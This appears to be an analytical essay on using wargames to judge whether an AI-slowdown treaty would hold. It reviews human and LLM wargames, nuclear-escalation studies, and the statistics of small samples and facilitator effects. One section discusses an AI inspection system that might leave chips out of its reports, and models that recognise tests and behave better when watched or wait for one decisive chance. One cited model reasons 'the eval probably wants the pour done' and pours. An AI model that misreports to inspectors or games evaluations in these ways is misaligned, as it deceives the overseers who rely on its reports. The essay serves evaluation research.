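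They also looked for steps that would help no matter who was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have taken over. The parties to a slowdown could agree on steps like these in advance, because taking them doesn't require accusing anyone.

Only 17 of the 50 participants in those four runs were current or former officials, and 11 of those 17 were in the same session. The other 33 participants were analysts at RAND and elsewhere. The runs are better evidence of the questions a government would face than of what it would decide.

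Another report, *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), covers six runs of a scenario more like a race. American intelligence learns that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American firm says it has already reached AGI and asks for government support.

The players disagreed about what to do. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed up American work. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. How much risk players would take also depended on how long they thought the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage. State A's choice in the arithmetic above depends on these same beliefs. Players with the same briefing held different ones, so whether State A seeks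 a treaty may depend on who makes the decision.

More recent exercises have mostly used this format. For a third *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants on the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped to create. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, used RAND's method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, who played members of a cabinet. These exercises are a reasonable way to prepare governments for a crisis, but they don't test whether another government would keep a promise.

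CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise in which members of Congress from both parties played Washington against an AI agent playing Beijing. The agent was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The exercise could be good practice in defending against hackers, but it would be a poor test of whether China would respect a treaty. The documented operations don't include those China considered and rejected, so an agent trained on them may well attack too readily.

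RAND could adapt its format to test defection with little extra work. A second group in another room could play the Chinese leadership, and each group could hear the other's decisions as news in the second turn. If the game started with a treaty in force and let players order secret research, two hours might be enough to see whether suspicion in one group leads to cheating in the other.

### Do the games agree independently?

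The exercises all broadly show that if leaders believe the first to build the most advanced AI will gain a lasting advantage, they have a strong reason to refuse a slowdown, cheat on it or attack whoever is ahead. Runners-up attacked in Intelligence Rising, the United States ignored China's proposal in Optimal China, and the RAND players who believed in such an advantage favoured more aggressive action.

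This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures exercises both assume that the most advanced AI brings enormous power, so it's no surprise that their players fight over it. Their players and designers also come largely from the same circles. RAND recruits more widely, but its AGI work and Intelligence Rising have both received money from funders who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says its donors don't influence its findings, and there is no evidence that they do. The overlap could still affect which scenarios people think are worth playing.

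RAND's exercises provide partly independent evidence, because the players could argue about whether the advantage was real. Those who doubted it recommended different policies from those who didn't. This supports the idea that beliefs about the advantage drive the decision, but it also shows that real leaders may not believe the advantage is real.

Mathematical models don't settle the matter either. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analyses the race as a series of formal games and finds that conditions for cooperation can appear when the growing risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems are included. This is a useful check on the logic, but a model that predicts sabotage because it assumes a huge prize for winning doesn't confirm a wargame that makes the same assumption.

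The games give conflicting evidence about whether a pause can last. Treaties usually broke down in Intelligence Rising, but the pause in Plan A succeeded. Plan A's organisers gave the leading country a government determined to make the pause work, whereas the players in Intelligence Rising were left to decide whether they wanted one. If this difference explains the results, the leading country's commitment may matter more than the exact terms of the treaty.

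A designer who doubts that the first country to build advanced AI will stay ahead could provide a better test by making a game in which the loser might catch up within two years, at a high but bearable cost. If runners-up still attacked about as often as they do in Intelligence Rising, the finding would no longer depend on how much the winner gains. If they mostly stopped attacking, the drafters of the slowdown treaty would learn that helping the losing side catch up might protect the treaty better than adding inspectors would.

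## Can a game show what an AI system would do?

An AI system that analyses data for the inspectors could break the slowdown treaty on its own by leaving some of Firm B's chips out of its reports. To find out whether it would, organisers can ask a person to play the system or let a real AI model play.

### A person playing the AI

In the AI Futures Project's exercises, a person plays the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler, an AI researcher, describes playing that role for an afternoon. About a dozen people sat around a table, with roles including the American president, a chief of staff and one man who represented everyone working on AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months, during which the AI became more capable, including at training even more powerful systems. Adler began by rolling dice to determine the AI's values, and the result was an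 AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity.

That game couldn't show whether a real AI would be disposed to defect, because a dice roll set the AI's goals. If the dice make the AI untrustworthy in half of all games, and it breaks the treaty in about half, that rate mostly reflects the odds of the roll. The game can show only what might follow from those goals, such as what the AI tries and whether anybody notices. In the exercise where China sought a pause, the American firms missed the AI's desire for power because their safety tests were mainly designed to catch flagrant misconduct, which this AI would have avoided. Real firms could check whether their own tests have the same gap.

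Even when dice determine an AI's goals, the player still has to work out what an AI with those goals would do. The misaligned AIs that refused to build successors they couldn't control had goals that gave them a reason for caution. In another exercise, the American AI stopped helping to develop more capable systems until people it trusted ran the company, though it was still willing to sabotage China's progress. A real AI might instead build the dangerous successor because a rival's AI would otherwise do so first, which is also why human firms race. The exercises show that both kinds of behaviour are conceivable, but not which is more likely.

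Adler also notes that he is "not actually a superintelligence", so his plans were probably all worse than a real one's. If someone playing the role of the inspection system finds a way to hide chips that would work in reality, a more capable system could probably find it too. If the player finds none, that is even weaker evidence of safety than it would be if the player were representing a human team.

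The other players may try to fill this gap with their own opinions. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes an exercise in which the AI openly went rogue and the players shut down servers around the world. The shutdown took a few months, by which time a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. The players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone, perhaps by a method "we'd never even think of", so they counted the game as a loss. They could have given that opinion without playing. The slow shutdown is a more useful finding, because the parties to a treaty could agree on a faster procedure in advance.

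### Three models in a nuclear crisis

The alternative is to let large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make the decisions themselves. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran wargames in which models controlled invented countries. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Some started arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

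Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games with three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. In each game, the models led two nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

Every turn, each model first assessed the situation, its own abilities and how far it could trust its opponent. It then forecast the opponent's next move and gave its confidence in that forecast. Finally, it chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides' actions took effect at the same time. The models could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. Any nuclear-level action carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that would make it more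 severe, and the opponent couldn't tell that it was an accident.

In every game, at least one side made nuclear signals, such as announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. At least one side reached the level of battlefield nuclear use in 95% of games, and the level of threatening a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but in two of these cases an accident escalated GPT-5.2's action beyond what it had chosen. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. Human officials, by contrast, used nuclear weapons in only two of Pauly's 26 Cold War games.

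The 95% figure may overstate how often a nuclear weapon was detonated. It counts every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, and Payne ranked threats against cities above limited strikes, so some of the games counted may have included such a threat but no detonation.

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a big enough lead in territory won the game. Threats against cities had their full effect on territory only after a side had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, the models read that survival required "decisive nuclear action" before the enemy was ready, and in another that "all options must be considered".

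GPT-5.2 played four games against the other models without a deadline, and it was restrained and lost them all. In eight games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it escalated much further and won six. This looks like the last-round defection in the prisoner's dilemma experiments. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, some of them more alarming, so Payne can't say how much of the change came from the deadline.

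### Do models play like people?

Payne's results led to headlines about bloodthirsty AI. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that treating games between models as wargames is a category error. In their view, wargames are for studying human judgement, and models can supply only "data on large language models, not on the human behavior that underpins conflict". They would rather use models to write scenarios, help umpires and analyse notes. They accept that Payne's games can teach us about models.

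Payne hopes models could also play thousands of games to test ideas about deterrence at little cost, if researchers learn where models reason like people and where they don't. Whether this works depends on how closely models match human players, and the comparisons so far are discouraging.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The experts formed 48 teams that advised the American president. Language models then simulated similar teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 available actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed with each other. Describing them all as strict pacifists or all as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices.

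Models may have become better at playing a character since then. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes games developed by the CIA and the technology organisation In-Q-Tel in which the models' assigned personalities could significantly change the course of play. But one small model often favoured diplomacy even when its personality called for something else, and the researchers didn't test whether the characters behaved like the people they represented.

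*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with graduate students in four simulations, including one about Taiwan and one about the Arctic. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so choosing at random would match the students about 17% to 33% of the time. By the second round, the models may have been no better than chance at matching the students. But only one group of students played each actor, and a second group might have disagreed with the first as often as the models did.

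On this evidence, Panda and Reddie are right about using models as substitutes for governments. If models played States A and B and kept the treaty for ten years, we would learn very little about whether the real governments would keep it.

### When the model is the one being tested

The objection is much weaker if the question is how an AI system would behave. Some researchers study models for their own sake, and *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) explicitly states that it does not aim to show that they mirror human decision-makers. Organisers can rarely recruit the actual president, but if the inspectors plan to use a particular model, they can put that model in the game. They can also run an experimental wargame thousands of times, which would be infeasible with people.

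But the model also has to behave in the game as it would in real use, and its behaviour can depend heavily on how the organisers word the task. Jensen and colleagues put multiple-choice questions about 151 nuclear policy scenarios to eight models, asking each question five times with the options in a random order. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer in all five runs only 43% of the time. For 24% of these questions, it chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in some runs but not others. Models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the two countries' real policies.

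Inconsistent answers make a single game unreliable, but enough repeated games can still show how often a system makes a given choice, provided the wording matches the real task. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) shows how much wording can matter. Models advised an invented country on the last move of a game against an opponent without nuclear weapons. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear attack in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. In a version where its side was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs in English. Telling it to do all its analysis in English raised that to 93%, although the strategic situation was the same.

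GPT-5.2 took part in Payne's games and both of these studies, with very different results:

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, without a deadline | Lead a nuclear power for up to 40 turns | Reached the level of battlefield nuclear use in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a nuclear power for up to 12 to 20 turns | Reached that level in every game |
| Touchent | Choose the last move against an opponent that can't retaliate | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on language and scenario |
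| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

A game lasting many turns gives a model more chances to use nuclear weapons than a single question does, so these percentages aren't directly comparable. But Touchent and Jensen's team both asked for a single decision, and GPT-5.2 launched almost every time in one study and almost never in the other. Touchent's instructions said that the leadership expected to win and that launching would win immediately without retaliation. Both results could accurately describe how the model responds to those tasks, but neither gives a general rate at which GPT-5.2 would recommend nuclear war.

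Organisers should therefore give the inspection system the same instructions, data and tools it would have at work, and then vary the wording to see whether the results hold. They should also test whether it treats both states alike. If the system reports hidden chips 95% of the time when the brief places them in State A, but 80% when it places the same chips in State B, State A has good reason to object to the system.

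The list of options needs the same care. Jensen and colleagues also asked models whether a state should cooperate with arms control agreements, with only yes or no as options, and two of the eight models recommended against it about 70% of the time. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a small sample of these questions, models picked it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation in all 14. A model advising State A might likewise appear to reject the slowdown when it would recommend accepting it once inspections improved.

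### New versions and old texts

Results about one model may not apply to the next. Lamparth and colleagues found that GPT-4o matched the experts on fewer actions than GPT-3.5 did, so newer versions don't necessarily act more like people. Two models from the same company also behaved very differently in Touchent's game. When their side was losing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 97% of English runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 10%. Jensen and colleagues say their results hold only for the exact versions they tested.

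The inspectors would probably replace their model many times over ten years. They would need to repeat the tests before each new version started work, and the treaty should specify who must approve it. Representing AI systems in a game set in year eight is harder because nobody has built that year's systems yet, and neither a current model nor a person can reliably stand in for them.

Panda and Reddie also suggest that models escalate because of the text they were trained on. Classic books on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve at length, but much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, while officials usually express their doubts in private. Panda and Reddie consider this explanation plausible but did not measure the effect. It can't be the whole explanation, since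 the models in Jensen's study rarely chose to use nuclear weapons, and those in Solopova's mostly justified their decisions in terms of cooperation and stability.

If a model is standing in for a president, the organisers should want to remove any bias caused by one-sided training text. But when the model itself is the subject, removing that bias would make the test less accurate, because the training text is one of the real causes of the model's behaviour. The organisers should worry mainly that the model will draw on different texts in the game than it would in its actual job. A story about two Cold War leaders may prompt a model to reason like a nuclear strategist, while a table of Firm B's electricity readings probably won't.

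### Models that recognise a test

A model may also work out that it is in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes two ways this could mislead researchers: the model might behave well because it is being watched, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Human players can mislead researchers for the same reasons.

Models show signs of believing they are being tested far more often during tests than in ordinary use. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of models' internal activity that found such signs in about 26% of problems from a well-known programming test, 16% of a test of destructive coding, and under 1% of real conversations with users.

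Evidence is mixed on how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less likely to express suspicion of a test. In some cases, the model became more likely to misbehave in situations meant to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another experiment, in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study from this year in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue a verdict on a model because the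 model seemed to recognise the test.

*SayDo* (2026) tested models both on single questions and while they controlled a simulated robot step by step. On hazardous tasks, models' visible reasoning suggested that they suspected a test in 19% of the single-question episodes and 6% of the step-by-step ones. Longer and more realistic tasks may therefore arouse less suspicion. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. That doesn't prove that suspicion made it safer, because an obviously dangerous task could arouse both suspicion and caution. In one episode, a model considered that refusing might be correct, decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured. Human players also sometimes guess what the organisers want and try to provide it.

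Wargames are especially prone to this problem because the organisers often tell the model that it is playing a game. Touchent presented the nuclear decision as a move in a board game because some models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. Claude Sonnet often launched when the decision was part of a game. Its launch rate is therefore better evidence of how it plays games than of what it would tell a real government.

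The more often a model recognises that it is being tested, the more distorted the result. Suppose the inspection model hides chips in 4% of the cases it believes are real, and never does so when it suspects a test. If it suspects 25% of the trial cases, the organisers will find hidden chips in 3% of the trials, which is close to the true rate. If it suspects 95% of them, they will find hidden chips in only 0.2% of the trials and could easily think the model was safe.

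The organisers could make the model less likely to suspect a test by mixing invented site reports with the real ones it analyses every day. Human inspectors would also need to check a random sample of real sites. If the model missed hidden chips much more often at real sites than in the invented reports, it might be telling the two apart, or the invented cases might be easier.

A model could still pass by behaving honestly until it got one chance that mattered enough. A person playing the AI can suggest what that chance might look like, such as the week when Firm B asks the system to approve its largest data centre. The organisers could then put the real model in that situation many times, with the files and instructions it would have at the time.

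## How much should a game's result change our estimate?

Suppose that in year six of the slowdown game, Firm B secretly trained a system past the cap. Before the game, the analyst thought the real treaty was as likely to collapse as to last. How much more pessimistic she should become depends on how often players in such a game would cheat even if the treaty were sound.

### Old odds and new odds

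Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in our estimate. The new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a result is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here the hypothesis is that the treaty is unstable, meaning that at least one party would break it within ten years. If a game's result is three times as probable for an unstable treaty as for a stable one, even odds become 3 to 1, or a 75% probability that the treaty is unstable.

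Nobody has measured how often players defect in games about stable and unstable futures, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the players are eager to cheat, and defect in 90% of games about unstable futures and 60% of games about stable ones. The likelihood ratio of a defection is 90/60, or 1.5, so a defection raises the chance that the treaty is unstable from 50% to only 60%. If nobody defects, the ratio is 10/40, or 0.25, and the chance falls from 50% to 20%.

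Suppose there are 100 games about unstable futures and 100 about stable ones. Eager players would defect in 90 of the first hundred and 60 of the second, or 150 games in all. Of those 150 games, 90 are about unstable futures, so an analyst who sees a defection has a 60% chance of looking at a game about an unstable future.

Now suppose the players are reluctant to defect, and do so in 30% of games about unstable treaties and 5% of games about stable ones. A defection is then six times as probable if the treaty is unstable, so seeing one raises the chance of instability from 50% to 86%. A game without a defection lowers the chance only to 42%, because these players usually keep their promises whether or not the treaty is stable.

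| Players | Defect if the future is unstable | Defect if it is stable | Chance of instability after a defection | Chance of instability after a quiet game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Reluctant | 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |

An analyst who can't tell which kind of players she had must average over both kinds. If the two are equally likely, a defection raises her estimate of the chance of instability to 65%, and a game without one lowers it to 37%. Most possible biases in a game therefore affect both how often players defect and how much a defection should change her estimate.

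The result also depends on the starting estimate, so two people who agree on how strong the game's evidence is could still disagree about whether the treaty is stable. Someone who gave the treaty only a 10% chance of being unstable would move to 40% after reluctant players defected, while the analyst who began at 50% would move to 86%.

Recording only whether somebody defected also throws away information. Suppose Firm B's team hid its chips by a route that engineers later confirm would work. If players find a workable route in 40% of games about unstable treaties and 10% of games about stable ones, finding one has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of instability. The analyst should decide before the game which results she will count, because almost any game has some feature that seems important afterwards.

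Tecott makes a similar point against fellow political scientists who recommended using wargames to explain outcomes rather than predict them. She asks why scholars shouldn't "update their priors" (their estimates before seeing the evidence) after a well-designed experimental game has been played many times. She means probabilistic predictions, and would distrust anyone who confidently forecast a crisis from one game. Bayes' rule supports both points. One game can change an estimate, but the size of the change depends on two defection rates that we can't learn from one game.

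### Twenty quiet games

Playing more games helps, but a run of games without a defection is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. Medical researchers face the same problem when no patient in a small trial has a side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives a simple formula for the highest rate that is still plausible after such a trial. If each game has a probability p of a defection, the chance that n independent games all pass without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

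For 20 games, the bound is about 14%, so 20 games in a row without a defection don't rule out a defection rate of about one game in seven. Ruling out a rate of 5% would take 59 such games in a row.

Small samples are more useful when the risk being tested is large. In Carter and Woolson's example, a cancer drug permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and all keep their hearing, doctors can conclude with 90% confidence that the combination damages hearing less often than the drug alone.

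The 14% bound applies only to players. It would also apply to governments if players defected at least as readily as governments do, but reluctant players defect less readily.

### When 43 games are worth about 12

The bound also assumes that the games are independent. Games run by the same facilitator usually aren't, because that person tends to make similar rulings and push the story in similar directions. Education researchers have to allow for this kind of dependence when students share a teacher.

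*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual correction for cases that share a group. If each group contains m cases and the correlation within groups is ρ, the effective number of independent cases is the total divided by 1 + ρ(m − 1). A correlation of zero means that sharing a group makes no difference, and a correlation of one means everybody in a group gets the same result. In the paper's example, 320 students in seminar groups of 20, with a correlation of only 0.02, provide about as much information as 232 independent students.

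Three facilitators ran the 43 games of Intelligence Rising. If each ran a third of them and the correlation was 0.2, we would divide 43 by about 3.7, so the games would be worth about 12 independent ones. Both inputs are illustrative, and 0.2 is at the top of the range in which most published correlations fall. The upper bound on the rate of something that never happened in the games would be about 7% if all 43 were independent, but about 22% if they were worth only 12.

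More games with the same three facilitators would add very little information. If the results of games run by the same facilitator have a correlation of 0.2, even a million games would provide no more information than 15 independent ones. Had ten facilitators shared the original 43 games, those games would have provided about as much information as 26 independent ones. Organisers with money left over should therefore usually train another facilitator before running more games.

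The facilitator probably affects some results more than others. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, calculated 112 such correlations for patients at 73 medical practices in and around Vermont. Half were below 0.02. The highest, 0.288, was for whether patients had received a routine blood test on time, which is largely up to the practice. Similarly, the facilitator in the slowdown game may have little influence on whether Firm B's team wants to cheat but a lot on whether the inspectors catch the cheating.

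This correction can't remove an error that all the games share. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, compare such an error to a butcher's thumb on a scale. With the thumb there, weighing the steak a hundred times gives a very precise wrong answer. They were discussing repeated runs of one AI model, but a mistake in the slowdown game's fact book would affect human players in the same way.

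Even a small chance that all the games share an error limits what the analyst can learn from them. By Bayes' rule, 20 quiet games with the reluctant players would cut the chance of instability from 50% to about 0.2%. But if there is a 10% chance that the game makes defection impossible, perhaps because the control team rejects every plan to hide chips, the same 20 games would cut it only to about 19%. At that point, asking an outsider to check the rules would be much more useful than playing another game.

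### Small risks over ten years

A game can also miss a risk that is small in any one year but large over the life of a treaty. Suppose each of the four actors in the slowdown has a 5% chance of defecting each year. The chance of ten years without a defection is 0.95^40, or 13%. But if players who behaved exactly like the real actors simulated just one of those years, 81% of games would have no defection.

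A quiet game therefore does little to distinguish this treaty from a much safer one. If each actor's risk were 0.5% a year, the treaty would have an 82% chance of ten quiet years, and 98% of one-year games would be quiet. An analyst who thought the two risk levels equally likely before the game would still put the chance of the higher one at 45% after a quiet result.

Showing that a treaty is safe in this way would take an impractical number of games. For the treaty to have a 90% chance of ten quiet years, each actor's risk would have to be about 0.26% a year. The organisers would need about 285 quiet one-year games in a row to establish that with 95% confidence.

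Playing all ten years in one afternoon doesn't solve the problem. In a game of four moves, each move covers two and a half years, but players may feel only as tempted to defect as they would at a single moment. If each player has a 5% chance of defecting per move instead of per year, 44% of the games will end without a defection, compared with 13% of the real treaties.

The 13% also depends on the risk being the same every year and independent between actors. If the analyst thinks the risk is equally likely to be zero for all four actors or 10% a year for all four, the average is still 5%, but the chance of ten quiet years is about 51%. Defections may also come in clusters, since one party's cheating gives the others a reason to cheat. Organisers will probably learn more by playing the weeks when the treaty is under most strain and separately estimating how often such weeks would occur.

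### What a comparison can cancel

To test whether a change would make the treaty safer, the organisers can run an experimental wargame. Following Goldblum and Reddie, they would randomly assign each group to a control version with announced inspections or a treatment version with surprise inspections.

Suppose real firms would cheat on 40% of treaties with announced inspections and 20% of treaties with surprise inspections, but players cheat only half as often as real firms. The games will then show cheating rates of 20% and 10%. Both rates are too low, but the analyst will still correctly conclude that surprise inspections halve cheating, because the players' reluctance cancels out of the ratio. It does, however, shrink the difference between the rates from 20 percentage points to 10.

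A bias doesn't cancel if it affects one version of the game more than the other. Surprise inspections may work partly because executives are afraid of prison, which players don't face. In reality, such inspections might reduce cheating from 40% to 10%, but in the game only from 40% to 30%. Running more games would measure the wrong effect more precisely. A brief that spends a page on surprise inspections can also lead players in that version alone to guess what the designers expect and act accordingly.

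A very strong bias can hide an effect completely. If players are so cautious that nobody cheats in either version, or so reckless that everybody does, the two versions will look the same no matter how well the inspections would work.

Comparisons also need a lot of games. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in cheating from 40% to 20%, the organisers would have to run each version about 80 times. League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, say that most of the supposedly analytic wargames they have reviewed lack adequate statistics and have too few control games.

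League and Dawson's own small trial with AI players shows why the controls matter. The models avoided war in a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, and did so again when one country received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. This suggests that the objective caused the escalation, though they ran each version only a few times. They also can't say why the first two versions were much calmer than Payne's games, because they both left out his fixed goals and let the models write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. They would need to test those two changes separately.

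Even a perfect comparison would not show whether the treaty would survive, because surprise inspections could halve cheating and still leave the treaty likely to collapse.

### The International Crisis War Game

The International Crisis War Game is Schneider's series of games on cyber weapons and nuclear command. *Wargaming as a Methodology* (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer, 2021) presents it as a model for experimental wargames and gives priority to repetition, control and results that apply beyond one case.

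Each team played the cabinet of a country called Our State. In the first scenario, a neighbour called Other State stirred up an uprising in a disputed region of Our State and seized the region. In the second, Other State invaded and considered being the first to use nuclear weapons. Teams chose from 16 actions and explained their plans in writing.

Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned the teams to four groups. One group had a cyber weapon that could stop Other State from launching its nuclear weapons. Another had a weakness that would let Other State do the same to them. A third had both, and the control group had neither. Much of the earlier literature had treated the weakness as the main danger because it might tempt a government to strike first.

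| Group | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Weapon and weakness | 38% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only 9% did in the second. The cyber weapon was more dangerous than the weakness, apparently because it made teams overconfident. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote about disabling or destroying Other State's nuclear forces. Of these, 39 planned to use a cyber attack, including 19 that combined it with other kinds of attack.

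If about 110 teams played the second scenario, in two groups of equal size, roughly nine of the 55 teams with the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons and none of the 55 without it did. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about three times in a thousand. The gap between 21% and 11% is about six teams against three, which could easily be due to chance.

Nobody in the control group used nuclear weapons, so the study couldn't show that the weakness made nuclear use rarer. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the weakness encouraged restraint, but they rely mainly on what players said about their reasons. In the second scenario, 48% of players in the group with only the weakness said it had led to greater nuclear restraint. Even when no team in a group used nuclear weapons, the true rate of use could be as high as about 10%, because there were fewer than 30 teams in the group.

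Some teams responded to the weakness by letting lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons or by automating the launch, a worrying effect that a count of nuclear strikes misses. One team authorised commanders to retaliate if Other State attacked the command system, even without a nuclear attack. Such arrangements could start a war by accident months after the point where the game stopped.

This wasn't really a wargame by Sabin's two conditions, because nobody played Other State and nobody decided what the teams' plans achieved. The researchers left out both roles so that every team would face the same situation. They had worried that players with only one move would behave rashly, but many wrote plans that depended on what Other State did next. These plans still don't show what the teams would have done once Other State replied.

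The cyber weapon was also much more powerful than a real one would probably be. The researchers made it so powerful deliberately, because if even that weapon made no difference, they could be fairly sure a weaker one wouldn't either. But it did make a difference, so the study doesn't show whether a more realistic weapon would have the same effect. The researchers want later studies to vary the weapon.

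### SIGNAL

SIGNAL is an online game much more like a board game, so researchers could run it far more often. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) used it to test whether small nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. Some strategists think a country with such weapons can better deter limited attacks. Others worry that leaders will be more willing to use a small weapon than a large one.

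Three players compete for five rounds on a map of hexagons. They score by building towns and bases, collecting resources and avoiding the loss of territory. Two of them have nuclear weapons. In 209 control games, those two had only large weapons that each permanently destroy six hexagons. In 216 treatment games, they also had small weapons that destroy one hexagon, and others that disable infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse. Fixed rules settle every move, so no control team influences the outcome, though whoever wrote the rules still does.

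The odds of nuclear use were 2% higher with the extra weapons, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about a third to a rise of more than half, so even 425 games can't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

Reddie and Goldblum repeated the analysis without the last round to allow for last-round defection. The increase in the odds grew to 24% but was still not significant. Dropping the last round can't remove any effect that knowing when the game would end had on play in earlier rounds.

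The researchers also surveyed 208 people, who advised an imaginary leader about a new enemy base, an anonymous cyber attack and a nuclear threat. The extra weapons more than tripled the odds that a respondent would recommend nuclear use, a statistically significant result.

Reddie would expect the game to be the better guide. In the World Economic Forum's *Researchers want you to play this game to understand the risks* (2019), he argues that survey respondents have "no skin in the game", whereas players have something to win or lose. Players may also pay more attention. When Schneider and colleagues gave their own scenario to online players and survey respondents, 97.5% of the players answered questions about it correctly, compared with 73% of the respondents.

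The list of options may explain part of the gap between SIGNAL and the survey. Respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked, and those with the extra weapons had more nuclear options to choose from. When the researchers counted only each person's top recommendation, the effect of the extra weapons was smaller and no longer significant.

A bigger problem is that SIGNAL's players used nuclear weapons so readily, in about 73% of the control games, whereas Pauly's Cold War officials used them in 8% of theirs. Losing six hexagons in a game is far less serious than losing a city. A main argument against small nuclear weapons is that they weaken people's moral reluctance to use any nuclear weapon, and a game can't test this well if its players show so little reluctance to begin with. Comparing the two versions of SIGNAL doesn't cancel this bias, even though both share it.

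Critics have also objected to the choice of players. *Next-generation wargames* (Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues) proposed games of this kind. *Applying wargames to real-world policies* (Oberholtzer, Doll and colleagues, 2019) questioned whether people outside the national security elite can stand in for senior officials. SIGNAL's players included people from a Berkeley research laboratory's participant pool and from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

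Reddie and Goldblum reply that education, knowledge of nuclear issues and work in national security had no significant effect on whether players used nuclear weapons. They also cite research that found little difference between elites and other people. But someone can work in national security without having advised a president. Players also used the large nuclear weapons significantly more in games with more people from that field, though this may be a coincidence, since the researchers tested many such relationships.

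The researchers have summarised SIGNAL's main result in different ways. Lakkaraju (2023), in *Experimental Wargaming and Simulations*, reports no statistically significant difference in nuclear use. Goldblum and Reddie wrote that they found "some support" for the theory that small weapons make nuclear use more likely. "Some support" is a fair summary of the survey but too strong for the game.

### Estimating the likelihood ratio

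Neither study can show how its players compare with real leaders in a nuclear crisis. In Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war*, Goldblum points out that nobody wants real-world experiments with nuclear weapons. There is more evidence about treaties, because history includes many that lasted and many that collapsed.

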